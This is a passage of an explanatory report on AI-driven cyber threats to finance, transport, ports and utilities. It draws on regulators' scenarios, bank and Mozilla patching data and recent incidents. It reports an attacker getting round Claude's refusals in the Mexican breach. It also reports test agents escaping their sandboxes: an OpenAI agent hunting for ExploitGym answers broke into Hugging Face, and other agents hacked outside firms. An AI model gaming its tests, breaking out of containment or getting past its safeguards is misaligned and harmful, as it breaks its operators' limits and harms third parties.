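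Custom-built software is less likely to fail everywhere at once, but its small suppliers often take longer to patch it. The IMF note raises this problem for developing countries, whose institutions rely more on such suppliers. It says AI's limited effectiveness against custom systems gives partial protection, but elsewhere warns that AI can exploit old and specialised code that few human attackers understand. These claims are hard to reconcile and the note offers little evidence for either, so a bank would be unwise to treat custom software as a defence.

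Shared software also weakens the incentive to look for flaws. If a thorough check of a common library cost $100,000 and saved each of ten banks $30,000 in expected losses, it would be worth $300,000 to the banks together, but no bank would pay for it alone. Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that firms may invest too little in finding and disclosing flaws, and see this as a reason for coordinated scanning.

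Nobody has a full record of which banks rely on the same software. EU law requires many financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers, but the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) warns that some firms are exempt and that the registers may miss open-source components further down the supply chain. Authorities may therefore not learn which banks share a component until it fails.

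### How the damage would spread

Banks pay each other throughout the day, and many rely on incoming money to cover what they send out. If a technical fault stops a large bank from sending payments, the banks waiting for its money may run short of cash and delay their own payments, even though their computers still work.

A software failure can also spread through trading. A clearing house stands between the buyer and the seller in a trade and requires both to post collateral, known as margin, as prices move. A firm whose systems are down may miss a margin payment even though it has plenty of money, and other firms may struggle to tell whether it is insolvent. Settlement, the final exchange of securities for money, can also stop, leaving buyers without securities they had planned to sell or borrow against. Firms short of cash might then sell other assets quickly, pushing down prices for everyone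 who holds them. Adrian and colleagues want authorities' cyber exercises to include missed settlements, funding stress, margin calls and forced sales, as well as technical recovery.

Payment, clearing and settlement systems are especially important because they are hard to replace. Customers may have a card from another bank if their own bank is down, but a country cannot switch to a different settlement system at short notice. The Bank of Finland Bulletin's *Working together against new AI enhanced cyber threats* warns that, at worst, a single attack could spread through such systems.

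Adrian and colleagues cite two small-scale incidents that did not involve AI as evidence that operational trouble can spill into core markets. TARGET, which settles payments between banks in the euro area, had an outage in February 2025, and the Bank of England's equivalent system had a technical problem in 2023. Neither caused a financial crisis, so they are also evidence that markets can cope with a short interruption. A long one would be harder to absorb, particularly during an attack whose extent nobody knew.

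A loss of confidence could spread the damage even between banks that have no technical link. Customers who see several banks fail may wonder whether theirs is next and move their money. If enough of them do so, a sound bank can run short of cash. A depositor with rent to pay has good reason to leave a bank that might be unable to make payments tomorrow, although the ESRB describes such transfers as irrational. Reassurance alone is therefore less likely to stop them.

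Authorities outside the EU share the concern about simultaneous failures. In a letter to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors at the end of August, Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, called the cyber risk from frontier AI the "most immediate concern". He asked firms to prepare for disruption at several institutions or shared technologies at once, according to *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026).

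### What an attack costs and who gains

All of this depends on how many people can afford to attack. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a complete attack uses about 100 million tokens, the small units of text that developers use to measure and price a model's work. At mid-2026 prices, that would cost about $5,000–$10,000 with Mythos Preview, about a fifth as much with other frontier models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and as little as $50–$100 with cheaper models such as Grok or DeepSeek.

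The BIS prices are per attempt. Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, in 3 of 10 attempts, so each success would have cost roughly $17,000–$33,000 at those prices. A cheap model may fail every time. The estimates also became outdated quickly, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median run through the much harder Zero Energy network cost $168.

Even $33,000 is small compared with what a criminal group could steal from a bank. The saving probably changes little for experienced groups that already attack large banks. It matters more for people who previously lacked the skills, and for smaller institutions that were not worth attacking before. The ESRB expects the number of potential attackers to grow significantly.

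Aldasoro and colleagues think the costs still favour attackers, even though cheaper searches help defenders too, because defenders have to cover every system. For example, a bank that spends $1,000 scanning each of its 1,000 systems would pay $1 million per sweep, and might have to repeat it when a better model appears. An attacker could spend $1,000 on one system and stop if the search succeeds. Banks also have to pay for repairs, testing and monitoring, and Aldasoro and colleagues expect their computing bills to rise as attacks become cheaper and more frequent. The European Central Bank came to a similar view in November, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026).

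The argument is sound for a single bank but weaker for shared software. A developer has to fix a flaw in a common library only once to protect every user who installs the fix, and attackers then have to look for a new flaw. Over several years, this could remove old flaws faster than attackers can use them.

The ESRB also expects defenders to have the advantage in the long run, though its only argument is that earlier technologies followed this pattern. The forecast could prove wrong because developers keep writing new code, which brings new flaws, and because some old systems will never receive a patch. Aldasoro and colleagues leave open whether the surge of Firefox fixes will fade as the flaws run out or continue as better models find more. The optimistic view will have real support if the number of serious flaws found in well-maintained programs falls even as the models improve. Shares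 in several cyber security companies fell sharply when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but this is little help in judging the forecast, because it could mean either that the companies' products no longer protect customers or that customers can now protect themselves.

The Bank of England thinks the balance between attackers and defenders over the next few years depends on how much further the models improve, how soon malicious users get them, and how quickly firms speed up their repairs. Restrictions on the strongest models currently help defenders, but the Bank expects them only to delay misuse. It advises firms to plan for a lasting increase in patching instead of a temporary surge.

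### Three imagined crises

The ESRB illustrates these mechanisms with three hypothetical scenarios, without estimating how likely they are. In all three, it assumes that European institutions lack authorised access to models as strong as the attackers'. This assumption reflects conditions in mid-2026, when access was changing from week to week.

In the mildest scenario, organised criminals use AI to rob smaller banks, investment firms and cryptocurrency companies. Several cryptocurrency firms go bankrupt after losing their data, and one bank fails and has to be wound up or restructured by the authorities. Most other banks suffer only minor losses, and nobody attacks a central payment system. Most of the wider damage comes from lost confidence. Customers move their deposits from small banks to large ones, rating agencies downgrade the smaller institutions, and those institutions pay more to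 borrow.

In the second scenario, the intruders are foreign intelligence services that want to stay hidden. Within three months they have a foothold in most large EU banks and financial authorities. The banks notice oddities but dismiss them, and central banks remain convinced that nobody has broken in. Payments continue as usual. Over the following years, foreign competitors use the stolen information to win business from European firms. This would be a serious loss, but hardly a financial crisis in the ordinary sense.

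The last scenario is a crisis in which a hostile state obtains a powerful model and quietly enters Europe's payment, clearing and settlement systems, while Western intelligence wrongly expects it to attack the defence industry, energy and water. Fearing that the model will soon leak, the state attacks all these systems at once and spreads false information to frighten the public. It then passes the model to criminals and activists, who join the attack. Backup arrangements are inadequate, and the financial sector suffers severe and lasting damage.

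The Bank of England has its own three scenarios, which differ in how well defenders keep up. In the best, the backlog of unrepaired flaws stays stable, and the main problems are constant patching and occasional outages. In another, large firms defend themselves well, but a failure at a shared supplier disrupts many of them at once. In the worst, the backlog rises sharply, many firms have the same weaknesses, and suppliers cannot help all their customers at the same time. The Bank expects much more frequent and urgent patching in all three. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes cyber and operational risks as a more prominent threat than in July, citing better AI agents and open-weight models, but still judges the UK financial system resilient.

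The scenarios differ greatly in how much has to go wrong. The ESRB's most severe case requires a capable state, a mistaken intelligence assessment, successful intrusions into several well-defended systems and backups that fail together. A shared supplier can fail much more easily. The CrowdStrike update caused worldwide disruption without an attacker, and hurried patching makes similar accidents more likely. Losing a common supplier for several days is the more useful case for a bank to rehearse first, because the bank would need much the same recovery plan whether the cause was an attack, a bad patch or a precautionary shutdown.

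## What have banks and attackers done with these models so far?

None of those crises has happened. By December 2026, several large banks had searched their own systems with Mythos Preview and found enough flaws to disrupt their repair schedules. Officials in South Korea and India had linked AI agents to attacks on financial firms, and in India the attackers had stolen money. Evidence about both the banks' searches and the attacks is incomplete, because banks rarely publish their weaknesses and investigators can seldom prove how much of an attack the AI carried out.

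### What banks found in their own systems

Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026) gives the fullest account of the banks' early results, but relies mostly on unnamed sources. By mid-May, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley had gained access to Mythos, which JPMorganChase already had. S&P Global (2026) also lists Bank of New York Mellon.

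Mythos was finding between several hundred and several thousand weaknesses ranked low to moderate. Several sources told Reuters that the model was expert at chaining such flaws into a high-risk one. Banks therefore began patching some flaws within days that they might previously have left for weeks, and they expected to take systems offline more often to do it. Mythos also put them under pressure to replace ageing software whose makers would soon stop supporting it, because there may be no more patches once support ends.

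None of the sources gives the number of serious combinations, or how many would have worked against a bank's live defences. The change in patching schedules is better evidence than the count of flaws, because urgent repairs are expensive and risky, and a bank is unlikely to make them just for appearances.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority later asked firms how they were using and preparing for these models. They said AI was finding vulnerabilities faster than they could respond. In some firms, specialists discounted a large share of the findings, but the genuine ones still put considerable pressure on the teams that had to fix them.

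False findings also use up time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model reports 1,000 possible flaws and a bank's specialists can check 20 a day. Checking them all takes 50 working days. If 600 turn out to be false, the other 400 still need a fix, a test against neighbouring systems, approval for the change and proof that the flaw has gone, and a faster search doesn't speed up any of these steps.

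The FCA review describes a similar experience with minor flaws. Several firms had begun to rank flaws by what an attacker could reach through them, and paid less attention to each flaw's severity score. That is a sensible response to chaining, but it requires a firm to know how its systems connect. The FCA reports that the models are exposing weaknesses in how firms map these dependencies, and several firms described AI as a stress test of their existing security.

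The review names no firms and gives no figures, so readers can't tell from it how large the gap between discovery and repair is. But the admission is fairly credible, because a firm has little reason to exaggerate its difficulties to its regulator.

Firms also told the FCA that results depended less on which model they used than on the tools, controls and specialists around it. CrowdStrike, which had early access to Mythos, had a similar experience. Adam Meyers, one of its executives, told Reuters that his team spent a whole weekend working out how to use the model before looking for bugs. Smaller banks may therefore gain a lot from a cheaper model, but they are also the least likely to have the specialists.

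### How fast organisations repair flaws

The best broad figures on repair come from Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026). Verizon sells security services, but its report pools data from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces and insurers. Organisations fully fixed 26% of critical flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to fix one completely rose from 32 days to 43. These flaws all came from a US government list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, so they had the strongest case for quick repair.

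The percentage probably fell because organisations had more of these flaws to fix, not because they put in less effort. The median organisation had 50% more than the year before. An organisation that fixed 38% of 100 flaws in the first year and 26% of 150 in the second would have fixed 38 and then 39. This is only a rough check, since it combines a median with an overall percentage, but it suggests that organisations kept fixing flaws at about the same pace. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* reaches much the same conclusion, and adds that some programmes that pay outsiders for reporting bugs have closed because they could not handle the volume.

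AI-driven searches did not cause that backlog. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the incidents end in autumn 2025, before the surge in AI vulnerability research. Banks and their suppliers were therefore falling behind before Mythos Preview existed. No comparable survey yet covers the months since.

Mozilla is one organisation that did speed up. Its monthly count of security fixes in Firefox, reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison, stayed between 17 and 31 throughout 2025, then rose to 61 in February 2026, 76 in March and 423 in April. April's figure is about 20 times the 2025 average and nearly six times the March figure. The Bank of England and the BIS probably describe the jump so differently because they compare April with different periods.

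Claude Mythos Preview accounts for roughly 308 of the 423 Firefox fixes in April, or 73%. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes 271 of them to the model's first search, and these were released together in Firefox 150. Outsiders reported another 41. Mozilla found the remaining 111 itself, about a third with Mythos, a third with other models and a third by older methods.

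These numbers complicate what firms told the FCA about tools mattering more than models. Mozilla also stresses its tools. A few months earlier, AI-written bug reports were mostly worthless, and they became useful once Mozilla built a system that made the model prove each bug with a test that anyone could run. But Mozilla was already running that system with Claude Opus 4.6 before Mythos arrived, and the big jump came shortly after it switched to the stronger model. Part of the jump may be due to timing, because Mozilla released many fixes at once, but it is hard to believe that the model made little difference.

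Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Firefox runs each website in a restricted compartment, so an attacker usually needs to combine several flaws, even high-severity ones, to take over the browser. Mozilla's logs also recorded many attempts by the models to escape the compartment by a route that its engineers had already closed off, all of which failed.

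Over 100 people contributed code to the repairs. Mozilla also had advantages that a bank lacks. It owns the code, tests it automatically and sends updates straight to users. A bank that finds a flaw in a supplier's payment software can report it and wait for a fix. A bank would probably take much longer to fix 400 flaws found by the same search.

### What attackers did with earlier models

Criminals were already using AI before Mythos-class models appeared. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds, 560, had used Claude to prepare an attack, for instance by writing malware. Only 54 had used it to move through a network after breaking in, which is harder and does more damage.

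Over the year, attackers came to use the models less for getting into systems and more for working inside them. Anthropic's scoring system rated 33% of the accounts as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56% in the next six. The number of techniques an attacker used had become a poor guide to skill, since the least skilled attackers averaged about 16 and the most skilled about 20. The more dangerous attackers stood out because they had built software that let the model carry out one stage of an attack after another with little human help.

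Anthropic chose the 832 accounts because it had enough information to study them in detail, so they are not a random sample even of the accounts it banned. Better detection could also explain some of the rise in risk scores. Attackers who ran an open-weight model on their own machines would not appear in these figures.

The most detailed case from this period is a break-in at Mexican government agencies. According to an investigation by the security vendor Gambit Security, summarised by Crisanto and colleagues, a single attacker got into nine agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026 and took more than 150 gigabytes of data, relying heavily on Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Gambit estimates that Claude Code carried out 75% of the remote hacking activity. An entry-level subscription costs about $20 a month.

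The AI mainly saved labour. It sorted information from hundreds of servers, a job that would normally take a team of analysts, and adapted attacks to unfamiliar systems within hours. Claude repeatedly refused requests or asked for proof of authorisation, but the attacker kept finding ways round this. The attacker breached some of the agencies using ordinary manual methods. Routine patching, password changes and network separation could have dealt with many of the flaws involved.

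The extent of the damage is disputed. Gambit refers to records of up to 195 million people, but Mexico has only about 130 million, so the total must include duplicates or records of people who have died or moved away. According to SC Media, the tax authority and the national electoral institute both dismissed the reported breach. SC Media also lists Monterrey's water utility among the victims, which would make this one of the few documented AI-assisted intrusions at an infrastructure operator.

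### Attacks on financial firms since September 2026

South Korean banks began reporting breaches on 30 September. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reports that attackers exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more institutions. Shinhan Bank was the worst affected, with about 25,000 customers exposed. KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 and Hana Bank 89. The stolen data included incomes and loan details, which are useful to fraudsters.

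Investigators found traces of ARTEX, a Chinese-language penetration testing tool that uses AI to scan systems for flaws and work out how to break in. South Korean President Lee Jae Myung said only that at least some of the attacks showed signs of AI agents. In *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026), the security professor Lim Jong-in argues that human hackers would have needed weeks or months to plan attacks on this scale. This is a reasonable inference, though a well-prepared group can also plan for months and strike in a week. Lim also warns against blaming China because the tool is in Chinese, since anyone can download it.

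The attackers got in through supporting networks, which are less well protected than the banks' core systems, and took only some of the information there. Payments continued, and the damage was small compared with the 2025 breach at the retailer Coupang, which affected 33 million people. Hwang Suk-jin, another professor Lee quotes, thinks the attackers may have been testing for weaknesses before a larger attack.

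Attackers in India took money in a campaign that CERT-In, the national cyber emergency team, warned about on 9 October and again in an update in early November. Deccan Chronicle's *Cert-In* (2026) lists digital lenders, payment companies and cryptocurrency exchanges among the targets. CERT-In calls the group Crafty Falcon and says it used ARTEX and several similar tools. *MHA's I4C warns banks, fintech firms of AI-powered cyberattacks and machine-speed fraud* (Ranjan, 2026) adds that the attackers used AI agents to move the money and erase digital evidence.

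According to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026), AI agents cut the time between the first break-in and the final damage from days to a few hours. The attackers stole tens of millions of rupees, or at least a few hundred thousand dollars. CERT-In has not published a total.

The intruders in the Crafty Falcon campaign got in through unpatched software or badly configured servers. CERT-In has also described incidents, not attributed to any group, in which attackers altered business records and approvals without touching the payment software. The firms' own systems then made the payments, and nothing raised an alarm. An intruder might, for example, replace a supplier's account number and wait for the next payment run. Faster patching can keep some of these intruders out, but once they are inside, a bank needs someone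 to check changes to its records independently.

CERT-In also reports finding AI agents at companies, universities and government bodies elsewhere in India. The agents studied patches to write exploits for known flaws. The ESRB had warned in the summer that models could do this quickly, and CERT-In's finding is evidence that attackers have started using them this way.

In a third campaign, which came to light on 21 October, a Latin American gang called CyberCartel used agents based on Claude and Grok to steal passwords and other details from more than 400 institutions, including banks and payment apps, according to Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks*. Holmes's *How Bank Hackers Got Claude to Do Their Dirty Work* presents the case as what security professionals had predicted since April, when Anthropic announced Mythos. The case does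 fit that prediction in its use of automation, but it doesn't show that the gang had a Mythos-class model.

Evidence about other countries and sectors is weaker. Marcus (2026), in *Breaking news*, quotes an Axios report that US bank executives were alarmed by AI agents' access to accounts and were racing to restrict it. He also says agents may have played a part in a wave of attacks in Japan and one on refrigeration systems in France. Infrastructure operators therefore have far fewer confirmed cases to learn from than banks do.

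The Korean and Indian accounts describe weaker side networks, unpatched software and altered records, but do not mention zero-days. The UK's NCSC likewise found nothing new in the weaknesses behind the AI-assisted attacks it had seen by November. So far, attackers seem to have used AI mainly to exploit familiar weaknesses faster and in more places.

### Tests that broke into real systems

In July 2026, an OpenAI model under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had asked an agent to solve ExploitGym, the exploit-writing test described earlier, inside a closed environment and with its safeguards off. According to Crisanto and colleagues, the agent looked for the answers instead. It used a zero-day to reach the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions, and entered the company's live systems using stolen credentials and further flaws.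 Hugging Face reported limited access to internal data and credentials, and no changes to anything it offers the public.

*Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* (Muncaster, 2026) links the board's August warning to several other incidents in which agents escaped their tests and hacked outside organisations. These include Claude's breaches of three companies, which Anthropic disclosed in late July. In a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, though the institute reported no resulting harm. India's CERT-In has also disclosed that AI agents under evaluation gained unauthorised access to systems there.

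AISI's simulated networks had no defenders, so its tests could not show how a model would fare against a working company. At Hugging Face, an agent did break into a working company. The company detected the intrusion and used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. One case is too few to judge the balance between attack and defence. This one also involved an unreleased model, no safeguards and a great deal of computing power, a combination few criminals have.

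Hugging Face had no role in the test, which is worrying for a bank or a port. The agent targeted the company on a guess that it held something useful. Any organisation could be targeted in the same way, and it would have no contract requiring the developer to warn it beforehand or help it afterwards.

A case in Australia suggests that an AI developer can be slow to tell victims its agents have attacked them. In September, Australian officials said that OpenAI agents had hacked the Medicare database, which holds personal data on most of the population. OpenAI did not tell them until several weeks after the event, and did so through a generic public email address. Smalley reports that the company's chief strategy officer apologised to the Australian parliament on 6 October. OpenAI has since changed its rules to notify victims quickly, and cites a later case in which it gave notice within 48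 hours. Attacks in India went from entry to theft in a few hours, so even a 48-hour delay could be too long if an agent did serious damage.

*OpenAI models' Hugging Face breach is a red flag for bankers* (Crosman, 2026) treats the breach as a warning to banks that are deploying their own agents. A bank's agent, given a legitimate task, broad permissions and internet access, could break into someone else's system to finish the task, and the bank would then have to explain this to the victim.

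### Is the danger exaggerated?

Sceptics mainly argue that AI has changed little, because most breaches still come from stolen passwords and old, unpatched flaws, and that the companies raising the alarm profit from it.

The part about passwords is no longer true in general. In Verizon's data, 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw and only 13% with stolen or guessed credentials. This was the first time in the report's 19 years that credentials were not the most common starting point. In finance, however, 22% of breaches began with exploited flaws, 20% with phishing and 15% with credential abuse. Since phishing is often a way to obtain passwords, banks still have at least as much to fear from deceived staff and stolen log-ins as from software flaws.

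The timing supports the sceptics, though. Exploited flaws took the lead in data that ends in 2025, before Mythos Preview, so slow patching must explain most of the change. AI's contribution in that period was also mostly conventional. Fewer than 2.5% of the AI-assisted malware observations in Verizon's report involved techniques with at most one known precedent. Verizon summarises the right response as "Refinement, not revolution." Basic failures also remain common. It took almost eight months to correct half of the weak passwords and permission errors found in suppliers' cloud accounts.

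Some bankers agree that the change is gradual. Bank of New York Mellon's chief executive, Robin Vince, told investors in April that Mythos was an "entirely predictable evolution of the technology". JPMorganChase's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, described a continuum that the bank had long been dealing with. S&P Global took both remarks from earnings calls, where executives have good reason to sound calm.

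The argument about motives is somewhat persuasive. Anthropic sold Mythos Preview to approved customers at five times the price of its best widely available model, though it also promised $100 million in free credits. heise online's *271 Firefox flaws closed thanks to Mythos AI* recounts how commentators argued over whether Anthropic restricted the model out of honest concern, as clever publicity or because it was short of computing power. Crisanto and colleagues cite a count in which Anthropic used the word "risk" 336 times in 2026 and OpenAI 30 times. The count is weak evidence because it doesn't adjust for how much each company published, and a company that reports vulnerabilities has to mention risk.

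Security vendors also benefit from alarm, and many of the most striking numbers come from them. CrowdStrike reported an 89% rise in AI-enabled attacks in 2025 and forecast that more vulnerabilities would be found in the next six months than in the previous 30 years. The 89% figure depends on how well CrowdStrike can recognise the use of AI in an attack. The forecast looks exaggerated, given that new critical CVEs roughly doubled in the spring. Gambit's account of the Mexican breach calls for similar caution, especially because two of the alleged victims reject it.

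The Firefox figures are harder to dismiss. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* notes that the official notice for the release that fixed them contains only 41 CVE entries. Mozilla groups the bugs it finds itself, and three of those entries cover 316 bugs between them, so the low number of entries is not evidence that the total was inflated. Mozilla worked with Anthropic on the search, but it had to write and ship the fixes, and it published a sample of the bug reports early so that others could judge them. The security expert Bruce Schneier, who works for neither organisation, called the count "an extraordinary number".

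Those who take the threat more seriously can accept nearly everything the sceptics say about causes, because their own claim is about speed and scale. The autumn attacks support that claim. CERT-In saw attacks shorten from days to hours. Attackers hit several South Korean banks within about a week, and one person in Mexico did work that would once have needed a team. The EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, told S&P Global that existing ways of disclosing flaws and distributing patches could become "structurally inadequate".

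The present evidence supports the sceptics on how attackers get in and their opponents on how long a defender has to react. A bank that takes 43 days to fix a known flaw is too slow on either view, and both sides would tell it to fix that flaw first. They disagree about what it should do after that, which depends on how attackers use AI. If AI only speeds up attacks on old weaknesses, clearing the backlog and protecting log-ins will keep the bank reasonably safe. If attackers start to find zero-days in large numbers, the bank will also have to spend heavily on detecting intruders and restoring systems.

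Verizon's 2027 report should help to settle this. If it follows the usual schedule, it will cover incidents up to autumn 2026, including the first six months after Mythos Preview. A sharp rise in breaches that began with a zero-day would be strong evidence against the sceptics. If most breaches still began with flaws that had been public for months, the case for putting the basics first would be stronger.

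## How does the risk differ in transport, logistics and energy?

A bank that decides to fix its known flaws first can install most of the patches itself. The operator of a baggage belt, container crane or water pump often cannot, because the machine runs on operational technology (OT). Changing OT software may mean stopping the machine, bringing in the manufacturer and proving again that the machine is safe. A failure can also injure people. But staff can run some machines by hand, while nobody could manually process a day's payments between banks.

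### Why operational technology is slow to patch

OT tends to last as long as the equipment it controls, often decades. Corman (2026), in *Research-Driven Resilience*, told a US House subcommittee in May that most water systems use OT that its designers never meant to connect to the internet. Some makers no longer maintain the software. Newer equipment can be worse in one respect, because some of it won't work without an internet connection or has no manual backup.

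When a patch does exist, the operator still has to find a time to install it. An airport can stop a baggage belt at night, but a power station may run a turbine for many months between planned stops. Where software protects lives, as in railway signalling, the operator may need a new safety approval before returning the changed system to service. Many operators also leave maintenance to the manufacturer and have to wait for its engineers. Palo Alto Networks' *Protecting OT Environments from Frontier AI-Powered Attacks Starts with Operational Risk Prioritization* (2026) puts the usual patching time at months. Few people in the industry would dispute that estimate, although the company sells an alternative to patching.

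Faster exploits matter less to a turbine's owner than to the bank discussed earlier, because the owner is already exposed for months. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the turbine's next planned stop comes 180 days after a patch. If attackers need three weeks to build an exploit, the formula used for the bank gives 159 days of exposure. If they need half a day, it gives 179.5 days, about 13% more. The same change took the bank from no exposure to almost two weeks. The greater danger for the turbine's owner is that more attackers learn to use its equipment and have more flaws to choose from.

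Nobody knows how many more flaws there will be. Corman points out that OT products contain open-source libraries, but their owners often don't know which ones because the products are older than the requirement for a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists a program's components. An owner may therefore not know that a flaw like the one in wolfSSL affects its controllers. No maker of industrial control systems was a launch partner of Project Glasswing. Two OT security companies, Dragos and Nozomi Networks, had joined by July, according to Viakoo's *Daily OT Security News* (2026). They can find flaws in industrial controllers, but the manufacturers still have to write the patches.

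An operator that can't patch a controller can try to keep attackers away from it. Nozomi Networks' *How CISOs Should Rethink OT/IoT Cybersecurity Priorities* recommends asking first whether an attacker could reach the device and use it to affect operations. An operator following this advice would quickly patch equipment at the edge of its network and put barriers around a controller deep inside the plant. Nozomi sells tools for this kind of work, but the advice is sensible because a hurried patch to a controller can cause an accident.

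Governments give similar advice for emergencies. On 28 July Australia's cyber security centre, ASD's ACSC (2026), and its US counterpart, CISA (2026), published joint guidance on cutting vital OT off from other networks during a crisis, as part of a programme called CI Fortify. Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026) explains that operators should plan for losing the internet, telephone lines and suppliers, possibly with an intruder already inside the OT network. The programme is not binding, and it is hard to follow for an operator whose equipment manufacturer does repairs over a remote connection, because cutting off the network also shuts out the manufacturer's engineers.

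### Attacks on water and power in 2026

Obscurity used to give industrial equipment some protection. An attacker who wanted to disrupt a pump might have had to buy the controller or study its manuals. Security specialists say in Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) that AI now reduces the time and expertise this takes, while the ways into these systems remain much the same.

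In August US officials warned that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a device common in critical infrastructure, during a series of attacks on US water systems. The hackers changed the water pressure in some towns, and officials advised residents to boil their water as a precaution. Around the same time, according to a Telegraph report cited by Axios, Iranian-backed hackers broke into a British power plant, which then shut down for four days. The wider electricity supply was unaffected. The type of plant and the devices involved are unknown, so the case is weak evidence about the risk to other power stations.

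An earlier intrusion at a water utility is better evidence of how much expertise an attacker needs. WaterISAC, the information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) through which US water utilities exchange warnings, describes it in *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*. The attacker had no demonstrated knowledge of OT but used AI to find a possible route to the control systems within hours of entering the office network. The attacker pursued the route, but that does not mean they took control of the pumps. Still, the case is consistent with Mythos Preview's later success on the "Cooling Tower" simulation.

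Manual control has limited the harm so far. Corman says operators stopped most known intrusions into water OT before serious damage, or dealt with them by hand. AWWA's *Cyber threats expected on water systems* (2026) reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also refers to attacks that temporarily forced some utilities back to manual operation. This protection may weaken, because 57% of US water operators expect to retire within ten years and may take their knowledge of the valves with them. Hospitals need water too, and Corman chose to work on water partly because losing it for 24 to 48 hours could contribute to deaths.

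### What would stop at an airport

At many large airports, airlines share desks and gates using the same software from an outside supplier. It prints boarding passes and bag labels and gives gate staff the passenger list. If it fails, staff can write labels by hand and tick off names on paper, but each passenger takes longer and the queues grow.

The baggage system reads each bag's label to send it to the right flight, so a check-in failure slows the system down even when the belts still run. If the belt controllers fail as well, staff have to carry and sort the bags. An intruder who could restart a belt during maintenance might injure an engineer. Aircraft in the air would be unaffected until they landed, because air traffic control has its own systems, but they might then find no free gate.

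In September 2025 hackers attacked MUSE, the shared check-in software of the supplier Collins Aerospace. AI is not known to have played any part. Airlines at Heathrow, Brussels and Berlin went back to checking in passengers by hand, and Brussels Airport asked airlines to cancel about half of its departures for the following Monday. The attack on one supplier disrupted airports in three countries, and none of the airports could repair the software itself.

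A year earlier, the Rhysida ransomware gang had attacked the Port of Seattle, which runs both a seaport and the city's main airport. Maritime Reporter (2026) describes long outages that affected check-in kiosks, baggage systems and Wi-Fi, but the airport stayed open.

The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which was neither an attack nor caused by AI, did more damage to air travel. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put the cost at about $500 million. Most airlines recovered sooner. Delta's flights were still disrupted well after its computers were working again, because its crews and aircraft were in the wrong cities and the software that assigned crews could not keep up. A bank does not face this kind of delay, because its records are still in place when its systems restart.

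Aircraft themselves have a better record. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), a July report by the US Congress's auditors, notes no reports of successful cyber attacks on avionics, the electronics that control an aircraft. It also found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) follows all the key practices for certifying avionics.

Communication between aircraft and the ground is less secure. In a separate report in September, GAO warned that the text messages between pilots and controllers lack adequate authentication and encryption. Someone could send a false message cancelling a flight's clearance, which might cause delays or a safety incident. Pilots can check by voice radio if they are suspicious. An attacker doesn't need AI to find this weakness, and fixing it requires changing how aircraft and ground stations exchange messages, so patching one computer isn't enough.

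### What would stop at a container port

A modern container port depends on its terminal operating system, the software that records where each container is, assigns each crane its next container and controls which lorries may enter. Without it, the cranes may still work, but nobody knows which of several thousand containers a lorry has come for.

US Coast Guard teams examined several of these systems in 2025. *U.S. Coast Guard Cyber Report* (Sivesind, 2026) describes log-in pages open to the internet, ordinary office traffic on the same network as the terminal software, and core functions running on Windows Server 2008, for which Microsoft ended general support in 2020. Across the Coast Guard's missions, simple phishing got the teams into an operator's system 53% of the time, according to *High-tech boardings and old-school threats* (Murray, 2026). An attacker would not need a Mythos-class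 model to get into many of these ports. A model might help more at the next stage, when the attacker has to understand unfamiliar port software.

Many US ports also rely on the same crane supplier, ZPMC. According to gCaptain, Chinese manufacturers supply about 80% of the cranes in US ports, and most of those come from ZPMC. A flaw in ZPMC's crane control software could therefore affect many ports at once, although they may run different versions.

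Ships rely on satellite links to exchange cargo lists and arrival times with the port. In Ship Management International's *AI technology is placing maritime industry at greater risk of cyber-attack*, the maritime security vendor Cydome describes how activists cut off 116 tankers by attacking the company that provided their connection. A ship can navigate without the link, but the port has to plan its arrival with much less information.

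A port can work by hand only for a short time or at a low volume. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5,000 containers arrive each day and staff can handle 1,000 on paper. A five-day outage leaves 20,000 containers waiting. If the restored port can handle 6,000 a day, it can clear only 1,000 of the backlog each day, which takes another 20 days, and perishable food and medicines may spoil in that time.

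The shipping company Maersk did better than this in 2017, when the NotPetya malware spread from Ukrainian accounting software into its global network. The malware had nothing to do with AI, and Maersk was not its intended target. The company's chairman later said that staff had replaced or reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, and that volume had fallen by only about 20% because people worked around the missing systems. Maersk still lost $250–300 million.

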